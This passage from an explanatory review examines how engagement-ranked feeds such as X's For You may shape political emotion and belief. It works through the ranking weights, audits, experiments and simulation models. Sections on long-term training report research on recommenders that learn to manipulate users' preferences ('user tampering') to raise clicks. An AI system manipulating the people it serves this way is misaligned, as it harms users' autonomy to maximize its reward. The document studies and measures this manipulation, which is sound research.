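# Long-run effects of engagement-trained recommender systems on political emotion and beliefs

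## How an engagement-trained feed works and what is claimed about it

A recommender system, or feed algorithm, is the software that chooses and orders the posts or videos each user of a social media platform sees. Most large platforms do this by predicting engagement, meaning the clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time that the platform records. The platform also trains the system on those records, so users' past behavior affects what they see next. Critics suspect that this arrangement gradually moves users toward angry, hostile or misleading political content and changes what they feel and believe.

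Suppose a user of X (formerly Twitter) sees a stranger's post mocking the voters of the user's own party and types a furious reply. Two similar posts appear in the feed the next day, and the user replies to one. After a month such posts are common in the feed, and the user thinks worse of the other side than before. The system may have treated the replies as a sign of interest. Alternatively, the user may always have been this easy to provoke and the system only detected it, or an election campaign may have filled the whole platform with mockery. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist quoted in Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, favours the first explanation. He says people engage sometimes because they agree and sometimes because they are angry, and platforms treat both as a desire for more. The study behind his remark, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection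 of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), found that X's algorithmic feed is more likely to amplify posts that clash with a user's stated values than posts that match them. According to the Stanford article, X's ranking gives especially heavy weight to the chance of a reply.

### One pass through the ranking cycle

X is a convenient example because it publishes much of its code. It released the core of its "For You" feed in January 2026 and added a pipeline that outsiders can run in May (X, 2026). The working weights followed on 13 August, and *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("copying a link is worth 40 times a like"; Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest list of them. The best guide to the newest version, from early December, is *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, an outsider who reads through the code of every release with an AI model's help.

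When the user opens the feed, the system first gathers a few thousand candidate posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August code, describes two components that do this. Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and Phoenix looks for promising posts from everyone else. To find them, Phoenix needs a user model, which is a learned estimate of what the user will engage with. X builds this model from the user's recent actions and an embedding (a lasting set of numbers that training has attached to the user).

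Phoenix then scores each candidate. It does not estimate relevance as such. In the August version it makes about sixty separate predictions for this one viewer and this one post: the probability of a like, a reply, a repost, a copied link, a block, a report, and also quantities such as the seconds of viewing time. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

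Here p is the predicted probability of an action and w is the weight X has set for it. The table applies the formula to two posts, using eight of the actions. One post is the stranger's mockery, and the other is a holiday photo from an account the user follows that doesn't follow them back. The probabilities are invented. The weights are X's, from the December version, except those for replies and quotes, which are the August values.

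| Action | Weight | Mocking post: probability (invented) | Contribution | Holiday photo: probability (invented) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.708 | 2% | 0.014 | 15% | 0.106 |
| Reply | 5 | 6% | 0.300 | 1% | 0.050 |
| Quote | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 0.1% | 0.005 |
| Click | 0.274 | 10% | 0.027 | 5% | 0.014 |
| "Not interested" | −55.72 | 0.2% | −0.111 | 0.1% | −0.056 |
| Mute author | −58.8 | 0.03% | −0.018 | 0.01% | −0.006 |
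| Block author | −31.2 | 0.05% | −0.016 | 0.01% | −0.003 |
| Report | −234 | 0.002% | −0.005 | 0.001% | −0.002 |
| Sum (before rounding) | | | 0.242 | | 0.108 |

Posts from accounts the user does not follow then lose a quarter of their score, which leaves the mocking post at 0.182. It still ranks well above the photo, although the user is more than seven times as likely to like the photo. Nearly all of the mocking post's score comes from the reply term. If the system had estimated a 2 percent chance of a reply, as it might have before the user's first outburst, the mocking post would have scored 0.032 and the photo would have ranked first.

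The weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will take each action, not counts of what other people have done. One report therefore does not cancel 468 likes, a figure that circulated widely after the release and comes from dividing the report weight of 234 (ignoring its negative sign) by the August like weight of 0.5. X added a note to the code explaining that a report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like, so its weight has to be large to matter at all.

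The negative terms can still determine the outcome. In the example, the mocking post's score would fall to zero if the predicted chance of "not interested" rose from 0.2 to about 0.63 percent. Whether X's formula favours hostile posts therefore depends on how often the people who reply to such posts also ask to see fewer of them, which cannot be determined from the weights alone.

According to Mick, X also now labels posts that fish for replies, and X says predicted replies do not count toward a labelled post's rank. Without its reply points, the mocking post would score below zero, and the August code ranks posts with negative scores in a narrow band below all posts with positive scores. Mick could not confirm that this rule is active, because one switch is not in the public code. A post can also enrage people without fishing for replies. X keeps posts labelled as insults aimed at people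 out of the For You feeds of users who don't follow the account.

After scoring posts, the system lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author, spaces out similar posts and picks the top 50. About 35 of these reach the screen after visibility checks. These adjustments limit how much of a feed a single angry reply can fill.

X then records what the user does. A furious reply and a friendly one both count as replies, because the published formula has no separate term for anger. The user's list of recent actions is up to date the next time the system builds a feed from scratch, although a refresh within three minutes can reuse posts it has already scored. The user's embedding changes only when X trains the model on new records. All users share that model, and X says a person's negative reactions mostly affect what people with similar behaviour see.

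### Training on the next action or on long-term use

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) calls systems of this type engagement-based ranking algorithms. Its examples include Twitter's ranker of April 2023, which predicted ten kinds of engagement, and TikTok's of 2021, which reportedly predicted watch time, likes and comments. All these targets are immediate responses to the post being shown. None of them includes the feed's later effects on the user, so any change the feed causes in the user is a by-product.

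Platforms compare versions of a ranker in A/B tests, which are randomized trials on live users. Milli and colleagues note that platforms look for the versions that best keep people coming back. Months of retention data may therefore have influenced the weights in a formula that predicts only users' next actions.

Other systems learn from long-term use. Milli and colleagues describe one, by Agarwal and colleagues, that models when users return to the platform, on the reasoning that a return reflects considered preferences better than an impulsive click does. Such training could work against outrage if people who leave a session feeling bad stay away longer. It also carries a risk that next-action training lacks. If seeing certain posts changes a person so that they visit more often, the system learns to show those posts, even if nobody planned it. Much of the work with formal models of the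 loop depends on this difference between next-action and long-term training.

### Four claims that need different evidence

Public argument about "the algorithm" often runs four claims together. They can be true or false separately.

Selection is the claim that the system picks angry, hostile or misleading political posts more often than some baseline would. The evidence comes from audits, which record what the algorithm shows and compare it with that baseline. The usual baseline is a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Comparing the two feeds for the same user accounts for people's choice of whom to follow, since someone who follows angry accounts will see angry posts under any ranking. Milli and colleagues point out that the user may still prefer the more emotional posts from those accounts but have no way to ask for them, in which case the algorithm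 is showing what the user would have picked. They therefore also asked users which posts they wanted to see. A chronological feed is not a neutral baseline, since it favours whoever posts most often.

Reading the code cannot replace an audit. After X's January release, Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* questioned whether partial code would bring clarity, in part because the role of the Grok AI model in ranking was unclear. The August release addressed some of these doubts by adding the working weights and the code that trains Phoenix. But it came with synthetic data, and seeing which posts rank highest would require the predictions for real users.

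An audit provides no evidence on whether seeing hostile posts changes people, because a feed can be full of hostility and leave its readers as they were. If such posts do change people, they should do so in a chronological feed too. Testing for this effect requires changing what some people see and later comparing them with people whose feeds stayed the same.

Mutual reinforcement is the claim closest to the worry about gradual movement, and the hardest to test. It requires that posts change the user, the changed user engages differently, the system responds with more or stronger posts of the same kind, and those posts change the user again. Selection and an effect of exposure can both occur without this cycle continuing. For example, the user in the opening case might answer hostile posts for a week, then tire of them and start pressing "not interested", which would weaken the cycle. To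 find evidence of reinforcement, a study has to track both the feed and the user through several rounds. Ideally, it would also include a comparison group whose user models stop updating, because only that comparison isolates the effect of the system's learning.

Persistence means that the change outlasts its cause. Nature Asia, summarizing an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users, reports that turning on the For You feed may shift political opinions toward more conservative views, and that the effects persist after users go back to a chronological feed. This claim doesn't depend on a spiral, because one month of exposure could have a permanent effect. A spiral could also run for years and its effects still fade within weeks after the user leaves the platform. To test persistence, researchers have to measure people again after the exposure has ended.

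### Feed drift and user drift

Both the feed and the user changed during the month in the opening case. Feed drift is a change over time in what the system shows a user. User drift is a change over time in the user's tastes, emotions or beliefs, caused by what the system shows.

A user's feed can drift even if the user doesn't change. The system has little data on a new account, and its predictions improve as the user replies to posts, so someone who has always had a weakness for political quarrels gets more of them each week. The supply of posts also changes, especially around elections, and so does the formula. In Mick's figures, the "not interested" weight went from −43.2 in August 2026 through three intermediate values to −55.72 in December, while the like weight rose from 0.5 to 0.708. In October, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026),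 Musk said that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and completed reading. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm*, written about the 2023 code, had already warned that platforms often adjust their weights. A long record of someone's feed therefore reflects both the system's learning and the company's changes to the formula.

Drift in the user is hard to distinguish from drift in what the system selects using engagement logs alone. Suppose the share of political posts that a user replies to rises from 2 to 6 percent in a year. The user may have become angrier, or the system may have become better at finding posts the user would have replied to all along. To separate these explanations, a researcher could show the user the same set of posts at the start and end of the year, or survey the user's attitudes outside the platform. The researcher would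 also need a comparison group, because people change for reasons unrelated to their feeds.

In accounts of research, claims about what a feed selects are easily confused with claims about how it changes over time. Stanford's article on the X study states that the smarter the algorithm gets at reading behaviour, the further it drifts from what users care about. But the article describes a comparison between each user's For You feed and their feed of followed accounts. That is evidence about selection, and showing drift would require repeated measurements.

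### How studies measure feelings and beliefs

The outcome studied most often in this literature is affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, a survey question asking for a rating from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 50 points. The gap can widen because people cool toward the other party or warm to their own, so careful studies report the two ratings separately. Out-group animosity is hostility toward people on the other political side, which corresponds to a low rating of the other party. When the term describes a post, it means the hostility the author expresses.

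Researchers measure passing moods and beliefs separately, because affective polarization covers neither. For moods, they ask how angry, sad, anxious or happy a person feels, sometimes after every post, as Milli and colleagues did. For beliefs, they ask about the person's positions on policies or whether particular factual statements are true. A feed could raise anger for an hour without changing any of the other measures.

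Studies use different scales, so they often express effects in standard deviations (SD). One SD is the typical spread of an outcome between people, and an effect in SD units is the difference between the group averages divided by that spread. In a hypothetical example, if ratings of the other party have an SD of 20 points and a new feed lowers the average by 2 points, the effect is −0.1 SD. Results in SD units are still only partly comparable. Milli and colleagues divide by the spread of outcomes in the chronological timeline, where an outcome may be a reader's reaction to the posts just read. An effect of 0.2 SD on such reactions is different from, and probably shorter-lived than, an effect of 0.2 SD on a general attitude that people report weeks later.

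None of these measures shows what caused a difference. People who see a lot of hostile content already differ from others, because they chose which accounts to follow and the system learned from their clicks. Random assignment addresses this by letting chance decide who gets which feed. In a large enough sample, the groups start out alike on average in age, temperament, politics and everything else, so a later gap larger than chance would produce comes from the assignment. The experiment measures the combined effect of everything that differs between the two feeds. On X, moving from the chronological feed to For You adds strangers' posts, reorders the rest and starts a cycle in which the system learns from the user's behavior, all at once, so a difference between the groups does not by itself show which of these changes caused it.

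## Models of the loop between user and recommender

In a mathematical model, a researcher can hold the user fixed while the system learns and then let the user change too, which is impossible with people on a live platform. Such models can show how gradual movement toward hostile content could happen, but not whether it does, because the researcher chooses how the simulated users react and many of the results follow from that choice.

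### Feed drift with a user who never changes

Suppose hostile political posts make up 10 percent of a feed. The user clicks on 12 percent of the hostile posts and 8 percent of the others, and these rates never change. After every 1,000 posts, the system divides the next 1,000 between the two kinds in proportion to the clicks each got. In the first round, the user clicks on 12 of the 100 hostile posts and 72 of the 900 others. Hostile posts got 12 of the 84 clicks, so they make up 14.3 percent of the next round.

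The odds of a hostile post (the number of hostile posts divided by the number of others) grow at every update by the ratio of the two click rates, 12/8 = 1.5:

odds after n updates = (10/90) × 1.5ⁿ

After 5 updates the odds are 0.84, so 46 percent of the feed is hostile. After 10 updates the odds are 6.4 and the hostile share is 87 percent. Meanwhile, the platform's engagement figures have improved, with the click rate for the whole feed rising from 8.4 to 11.5 percent. From the logs, the user would also seem to have become radical, having clicked on six ordinary posts for every hostile one at the start and almost ten hostile posts for every ordinary one at the end.

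The growth compounds because the rule counts clicks, and hostile posts get more clicks partly because the system has shown more of them. A ranker like X's instead estimates the probability of an action each time a post is shown. As it learned, its estimates would settle at 12 and 8 percent, and the feed would then stop changing unless the weights or the supply of posts changed.

Even the compounding version slows down under fairly ordinary conditions. Most recommender systems explore, meaning that they show some posts without regard to past clicks to learn how the user responds. If a fifth of every feed is drawn at random from a pool in which 10 percent of posts are hostile, the hostile share never passes 50 percent. Boredom has a similar effect. If the click rate on hostile posts falls by one percentage point for every five points that their share rises, the user clicks on both kinds of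 post equally often when the hostile share reaches 30 percent, and the share stops growing.

| Hostile share of the feed | Start | After 1 update | After 5 | After 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks only | 10% | 14% | 46% | 87% | 100% |
| One fifth of the feed random | 10% | 13% | 28% | 42% | 50% |
| User gets bored | 10% | 14% | 28% | 30% | 30% |

The feed with exploration and the feed of the bored user look the same after five updates, so a study that ended then would not show that one has nearly stopped changing while the other will still change a lot.

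Exploration can also speed up the feedback loop if the user's tastes respond to what the system shows. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates a user who sees 5 out of 100 items at a time for 5,000 steps. The user's interest in an item rises after a click and falls when the user ignores it, though for some items the effect is reversed. Every design except purely random recommendation soon narrowed the feed to the five items whose appeal grew fastest. Adding a little noise to a system that knew the user's interests perfectly made those interests become extreme faster, because random picks uncovered the items whose appeal could grow fastest. Adding more noise slowed the process.

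A steady supply of new items was a better remedy. When the pool of items grew in proportion to time, the designs that kept exploring no longer drove interests to extremes, although a system that always served the user's current favorites still did. New political posts arrive every minute, but they don't necessarily meet this condition, because Jiang and colleagues let an "item" stand for a whole category. New posts mocking the other party, for example, can all belong to one existing category, which a system can keep recommending without running out of posts.

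### Opinions that follow the feed

For a single item that the system shows again and again, Jiang and colleagues also worked out a simpler rule:

μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b

Here μₜ is the user's interest after t showings, b is a constant push, and k sets how strongly present interest feeds into future interest. Interest that starts at −b/k stays there. If k is 0.1, any distance from that point grows by 10 percent with each showing and is 2.6 times as large after ten. A positive k thus describes interest that grows with exposure. If k is −0.1, the distance shrinks to 35 percent of its original size after ten showings. A moderately negative k describes a user whose interest returns to a normal level however often the item appears.

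The recommender decides how often the item appears, and so how fast the user's interest changes, but it has no influence on k. When k is positive, even random recommendations eventually lead to extreme interest, and when k is between −2 and 0, no recommender can produce it. The claim that feeds make interests spiral is therefore partly a claim about human psychology. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that interests are hidden and that studying the process in practice would require a good proxy for them.

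In a tutorial for control engineers, De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, apply the same kind of reasoning to political opinions. A user's opinion x lies between 0 and 1, and so does the stance r of the content. After each recommendation the opinion moves part of the way toward what the user saw:

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − α)xₜ + αrₜ

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the influence. To maximize engagement, the recommender shows content with stance 1 to anyone whose opinion is above 0.5 and content with stance 0 to everyone else. If α = 0.1, two users with nearly the same opinion, 0.55 and 0.45, move to 0.84 and 0.16 after ten recommendations and approach 1 and 0 with more time.

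The result depends on the recommender's all-or-nothing choice as well as on the user. If the recommender showed each person content that exactly matched their current opinion, r would equal x and nobody's opinion would change. The rule also has no forgetting, so someone who leaves the platform keeps their last opinion forever, unlike in the decay models that matter for interpreting short experiments.

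De Pasquale and colleagues then add diversity by replacing the aligned recommendation with a random one in a share ε of cases. Opinions then fluctuate and stay away from the extremes, but with ε = 0.2 the moderating effect is small. The average stance shown to a user on the upper side is 0.9, so that user's opinion settles around 0.9.

In simulations of 100 users over 30 steps, repeated 200 times, more random content reduced polarization. It also reduced engagement, because the tutorial takes engagement to be proportional to x × r. This product is a questionable measure of agreement. A user at 0 agrees completely with content of stance 0, but the formula gives an engagement of zero. The formula makes more sense if x stands for interest in a topic, another reading the tutorial offers, but then polarization means that some people follow politics and others ignore it.

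De Pasquale and colleagues call random mixing crude. They prefer to guarantee each viewpoint a minimum amount of exposure and fill that quota with the posts that are otherwise most relevant to the user. This should reduce polarization by the same amount with less loss of engagement. It might not help people who mostly hear from like-minded friends, because in models with a social network those friends can keep driving groups apart.

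### Many users and one ranking

A ranking can also push people toward extreme content without changing anyone's views, because what one person clicks affects what the next person sees. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) models this process and tests the model on people. In the model, each user and each news item has one of five stances, from extreme left to extreme right. Users arrive one at a time, see a ranked list of ten items about the same event, click on one and may then like or share it. The chance of a click depends on the item's position in the list and on how well its stance suits the user.

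The recommender ranks items by popularity. A click adds 1 point, and a like or share adds a further η points. A second setting, λ, controls personalization. At λ = 0 everyone sees the same list, and at λ = 1 the left, center and right groups each get a list that doesn't count clicks from the other groups.

The behavioral parameters come from an experiment in which 432 people saw randomly ordered lists. Each step down the list reduced attention by a factor of about 1.09, so the top item of ten would get roughly twice the clicks of the bottom one if both were equally appealing. People preferred items from their own side. After a click, about 50 percent of users on the extreme left and 47 percent on the extreme right said they would like or share the item, compared with 30 to 40 percent of moderates and centrists. With η = 100, the average click is worth about 50 points from an extreme user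 and 30 to 40 from a moderate or centrist. That difference pushes extreme items up the list, where less extreme users on the same side are more likely to click on them.

In simulations, clicks became more extreme and more polarized as either personalization or η increased, and personalization had the larger effect on polarization. D'Ignazi and colleagues then let 1,534 people interact with live rankings of news on gender policy, vaccination, immigration and climate change. One ranking counted only clicks and was the same for everyone, while the other combined full personalization with η = 100. With the second ranking, left- and right-leaning participants clicked about 20 percent more on extreme news from their own side, mostly in place of centrist news. Centrist participants showed no significant change.

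The comparison ranking was also a feedback loop, since clicks raised items and higher items drew more clicks, but it moved centrist news close to the top, with an average position of 2.4 out of 10. In this setting, popularity alone favored the center, and the shift toward extreme news came with the extra reward for likes and shares and the split into political groups. The live test changed both at once, so only the simulations separate their effects. Each topic and setting had only three independent rankings, too few for a statistical test at the level of whole rankings. Tests on single clicks and on blocks of 10 to 50 clicks both found a significant rise in extremism for every topic except climate change. Polarization rose for every topic except gender policy.

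The experiment is good evidence that the behavior of successive users can make a ranking drift. It provides no evidence on whether the users themselves drift, because each participant saw only one list per topic and the researchers did not measure whether anyone's attitudes changed.

Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, model a TikTok-style feed whose users' opinions change. The model has 500 users with opinions between −1 and 1, and posts with k different stances, evenly spaced over the same range. Users can like, dislike or ignore a post. They watch a post longer when it is on their side, especially if both they and the post are extreme. The recommender favors posts that the user has liked and watched before and posts that are popular overall. Its rule for watch time draws on a field study that found that watching at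 least a quarter of a TikTok video significantly affected later recommendations.

Opinions follow this rule:

xₜ₊₁ = λ[w·c + (1 − w)xₜ] + (1 − λ)x₀

In this formula, c is the stance of the post, w is the fraction of the post that the user watches, and x₀ is the user's original opinion. The constant λ is the user's susceptibility to influence (unrelated to the λ of the popularity model), which Davidson and Ye set at 0.9. The last term pulls the user's opinion back toward x₀, and the tutorial's rule has no such term.

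After 1,000 steps, the outcome depended heavily on what posts were available:

| Stances available (k) | Result |
|---|---|
| 2, both extreme | Strong polarization, with over 90 percent of possible likes and watch time |
| 3 to 9 | Less polarization than at the start, as one post, usually neutral or nearly so, goes viral |
| 11 or more | Little change |

The result also depended on the population's initial opinions. With 21 stances and a recommender that concentrated heavily on posts it expected each user to engage with, a mostly neutral population became more polarized. The measure of extreme opinions rose by 69 percent and the spread of opinions by 34 percent. Under the same conditions, a population that was already polarized became somewhat less so. Giving more than half the weight to overall popularity reduced polarization in both populations, because everyone then tended to see the same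 mild post.

The moderating effect of viral posts comes partly from the model's formula for watch time, which has everyone watch half of any neutral post, whatever their own opinion. Someone who starts with an opinion of 0.8 and sees only neutral posts ends up at about 0.15. A committed partisan on a real platform might swipe past such posts and stay at 0.8. Davidson and Ye mention the formula as a limitation. They also mention that almost always only one post could go viral, so rival posts could not spread on opposite sides.

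Some models predict no change in the population's overall distribution of opinions. Davidson and Ye describe one by Lanzetti and colleagues (2023), in which the system can recommend content of any stance. They also describe a 2019 model of personal timelines by Perra and Rocha, in which only one of the ways of personalizing shifted a population that began evenly divided. Opinions did move quickly when the recommender was set to promote one side. A 2021 model by Rossi and colleagues, in which a single user was offered only two extreme articles, produced a spiral toward more extreme opinions. The models' results differ largely because the recommender has different content to choose from in each.

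### Why long-term training rewards changing the user

In the models so far, changes in users have been side effects. A recommender that learns from long-term engagement can get more engagement by causing such changes. Suppose a system gets 8 clicks per 100 posts every week by serving a user's present taste. It could instead show less appealing posts for three weeks, getting 5 clicks per 100, if those posts would change the user's taste enough to bring 12 clicks per 100 every week afterward.

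Reinforcement learning, the usual method for long-term training, adds up rewards over time and discounts later ones by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

total = c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …

With γ = 0, only the next week counts, so the system serves the user's present taste, which yields 8 rather than 5. Changing the user gives the higher total once γ exceeds about 0.75.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger and colleagues (2020) gave an early general account of what they call auto-induced distributional shift, a change in users or data caused by an algorithm's own behavior. A recommender could improve its results by attracting people who are easy to predict or by making its existing users easier to predict. They call the incentive to cause such a shift hidden when the learner does not act on it, and they warn that changing the training procedure can lead the learner to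 do so.

They also studied population-based training, in which an outer process keeps the best-performing versions of a system. Repeated A/B tests on retention select versions in a similar way, so they could favor versions of a feed that change users, even though each version learns only to predict a user's next action. No study described here has shown this happening on a social media platform.

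Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, applied the argument to media feeds. They traced the causal paths from each recommendation to later rewards. In the intended path, a good recommendation gets a click. In another, a recommendation may change the user's hidden opinions, which then affect later clicks. In their terms, user tampering is learnable if the system can raise its expected reward through this second path. A system exploits it if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned if content could not affect opinions. A system may therefore have an incentive to tamper but never learn to act on it.

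Their simulation offered 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Each of the five simulated users started with a set chance of clicking on an article from each source. For the "strong left" user, these chances were 40, 10 and 10 percent. The researchers assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side makes people more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a maximum of 75 percent.

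For users on the left, the trained system used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify their leanings. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, even though these got few clicks, and then it switched to left-wing ones. It tampered with every user except the centrist to get more clicks. Tampering can increase total clicks despite the early loss. Each right-wing article lowers expected clicks from the strong-left user by 0.3. If seven of them were enough to reach the maximum, they would lose 2.1 clicks and gain about 8 over the remaining 23 articles.

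This result depends largely on the backfire assumption. In the simulation, only opposing content hardens opinions, so a system that always showed users their own side would polarize nobody. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite social media studies to support the assumption but describe their version of it as greatly simplified. They also chose a learning method that provably converges on the best strategy. The simulation therefore shows what an ideal optimizer would do with those users, but a large commercial system might never find that strategy.

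It is unclear how much of the industry the argument applies to. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote that major platforms such as Facebook had begun to use reinforcement learning. But in 2026, De Pasquale and colleagues described such methods as largely experimental and not yet widely used. X's published formula predicts a user's next actions.

### Scoring a recommender by the changes it causes

One proposed defense is to reward the system for engagement according to a model of what the user originally wanted. A person who became interested in politics on their own would then keep getting a feed meant for someone uninterested in politics. Any better defense has to distinguish changes the system caused from changes that would have happened anyway.

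Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to do this before a recommender goes live. In their setup each user has an internal state, which contains everything that affects the user's future behavior. Preferences, written u, are one part of it. A post x is also a list of numbers, and its value to the user is the product x·u, which is high when the post matches the preferences. The user picks from a set of posts s according to a choice model:

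P(x) ∝ (share of x in s) × exp(β x·u)

Users are more likely to choose posts that better match their preferences, and a larger β makes the choice less random. Because the platform has data only on choices, the researchers trained a neural network on past sessions to infer users' preferences from their choices and predict how those preferences would change under a new recommender.

The network's predictions don't say which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid defining bad changes and instead name some "safe shifts" that they consider relatively harmless. One is no change from the initial preferences. The other is the change that would occur with a random recommender, which they call the natural shift and use as an approximation to having no recommender at all. They then measure how far a recommender's effects depart from a safe shift:

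D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜ(safe)]

D measures how much more the posts the user chose are worth under the user's present preferences than under the preferences the user would have had after the safe shift. If a post is worth 3 to the present user and would have been worth 1 under the safe shift, it adds 2 to D. D is negative when the posts suit the safe preferences better, so it is not strictly a distance.

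The researchers tested the method on simulated users, because nobody can observe real people's preferences directly. The table gives their results for three recommenders. The sum in each row is the total of the chosen posts' values under the user's actual, initial and natural preferences, with small differences due to rounding.

| Recommender | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
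|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-action | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term system got the most engagement, but it changed users so much that the posts they chose would have had negative value to them at the start. Its sum is 35 percent lower than that of the next-action system, whose sum is 40 percent lower than that of the long-term system with a penalty for unsafe shifts. The next-action system pushed users in the same direction as the unpenalized long-term system, but less strongly.

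These percentages depend on giving the three columns equal weight. On engagement alone, the unpenalized long-term system does 31 percent better than the next-action one. The penalty reduces engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. The paper describes this reduction as slight, but it is 30 percent, and few companies would accept it voluntarily.

A real platform would have to rely on the learned model of its users, which underestimated the harm. For a long-term system trained in simulation without the penalty, the model estimated a sum of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. It still ranked the penalized system well above the unpenalized one, so a designer could use it to identify the worse system.

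Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a recommender optimizing for the long term would act on its incentive to manipulate users. Their simulated users tend to adopt preferences that the feed can satisfy. In two regions of the preference space, users also choose more predictably, so the system earns more reward from users there. The experiment shows that the method can detect and reduce manipulation when it occurs, but it does not measure how often manipulation would occur with real users.

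### Narrower choices without any recommendations

Simulations can also start from real consumption data, which makes their users less artificial. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, used purchases on Amazon and listening histories from the music service Last.fm. They simulated two years of choices with eight kinds of recommender, each retrained monthly. An adoption rate determined how often users picked from the recommendations instead of choosing for themselves.

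Four months earlier, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, had concluded from Amazon data that the loop makes each person's purchases more diverse. In the 2026 study, heavier use of recommendations also raised individual diversity when the researchers compared adoption rates at the end of the simulation, especially for music. But when they followed the same adoption rate over time, individual diversity fell steadily in both datasets, even with heavier use. Comparing two groups at one moment can therefore give the opposite impression from tracking change over time, which is also a risk in studies of political feeds.

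The decline is weak evidence that recommenders narrow people's choices. It occurred at every adoption rate tested, including zero, at which nobody follows a recommendation. The way the simulated users choose may explain it, since 40 percent of the options they considered were items they had often chosen before. The measure, which records how unevenly a person's choices are spread over the items in their history, could also contribute. If that history keeps growing, repeat purchases will make the spread look more uneven even when tastes are stable.

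Effects on the whole population varied by market. As adoption of one recommender rose from zero to full, Amazon purchases became much more concentrated on a few products, and an inequality index (0 for perfectly equal, 1 for maximally concentrated) rose from 0.71 to 0.95. The changes on Last.fm were mild. Neither dataset contains political content, so applying these results to news or outrage requires assuming that people choose posts the way they choose household goods or songs.

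### The assumed reaction to hostile posts

In most of the opinion models above, people engage with content they agree with and move toward the opinions they see. A user who types furious replies to mockery from the other side engages with content they disagree with and doesn't move toward it. De Pasquale and colleagues concede that people also engage with content they find offensive or enraging, but they leave this out of their example.

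The result reverses if the model includes users' tendency to reply to posts they oppose. Suppose a user starts at 0.6 with α = 0.1, and the system has learned that this user replies mostly to opposing posts. It shows content with stance 0, and under the tutorial's rule the user's opinion moves toward that content, to 0.54 and then 0.49. The user is now on the other side, so the system switches to stance 1. The opinion then hovers around the middle, which means the outrage-seeking feed has a moderating effect on this user.

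The same feed polarizes people only if they move away from what they see. If the rule becomes xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α(xₜ − rₜ), the user at 0.6 reaches the extreme of 1 after six opposing posts. Under this rule, agreeable content leads users back to the middle.

| | Opinion moves toward posts | Opinion moves away from posts |
|---|---|---|
| User engages with agreeing posts | Extreme | Middle |
| User engages with opposing posts | Middle | Extreme |

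In all four cases, the recommender shows more of what gets a response. A platform's users are probably a mixture, so one system could polarize some people and moderate others while the average hardly moved. An experiment that reported only the average would miss both effects.

The models also reduce politics to a position on a scale. A calm argument for an extreme policy and an insult aimed at its opponents can have the same position, and none of the opinion rules distinguishes between them. The models leave out feelings toward the other party, so they would show no change in someone who read insults for a year and came to like the other side much less but kept the same views on taxes and immigration.

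## Which political posts earn engagement

On Facebook, Twitter and TikTok, political posts that attack the other side, express moral emotion or provoke outrage tend to get more engagement than other political posts. Researchers can measure this on real platforms by counting shares, comments and reactions, whereas in a simulation they choose how often users respond to hostile posts. Estimates of the difference range from about 2 percent to more than 100 percent, partly because only some studies adjust for how many people saw each post.

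### Attacks on the other side

Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analyzed about 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by US news outlets and members of Congress, mostly from 2016 to 2020. They counted the words in each post that named the account's own side or the other side, using lists of politicians and about ten labels for each party, such as "leftist". They also counted emotional words, including moral-emotional words, which express both a moral judgment and an emotion. They then used a regression to estimate how the number of shares changed with each additional word of a given type, controlling for the account's follower count and any links, pictures or videos in the post.

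| Each additional word of this kind | Change in shares |
|---|---|
| Names the other side | +67% |
| Negative emotion | +14% |
| Moral emotion | +10% |
| Names the author's own side | +5% (not significant) |
| Positive emotion | −5% |

Rathje and colleagues estimate that each additional word about the other side is associated with 67 percent more shares, so a post with two such words gets 2.8 times as many shares as a similar post with none. They call the 67 percent an increase in the odds of being shared, but their model predicts the logarithm of the share count, so the figure is a change in the number of shares. The increase per word was 99 percent for members of Congress and 41 percent for news outlets, with no significant difference between the platforms or between left and right.

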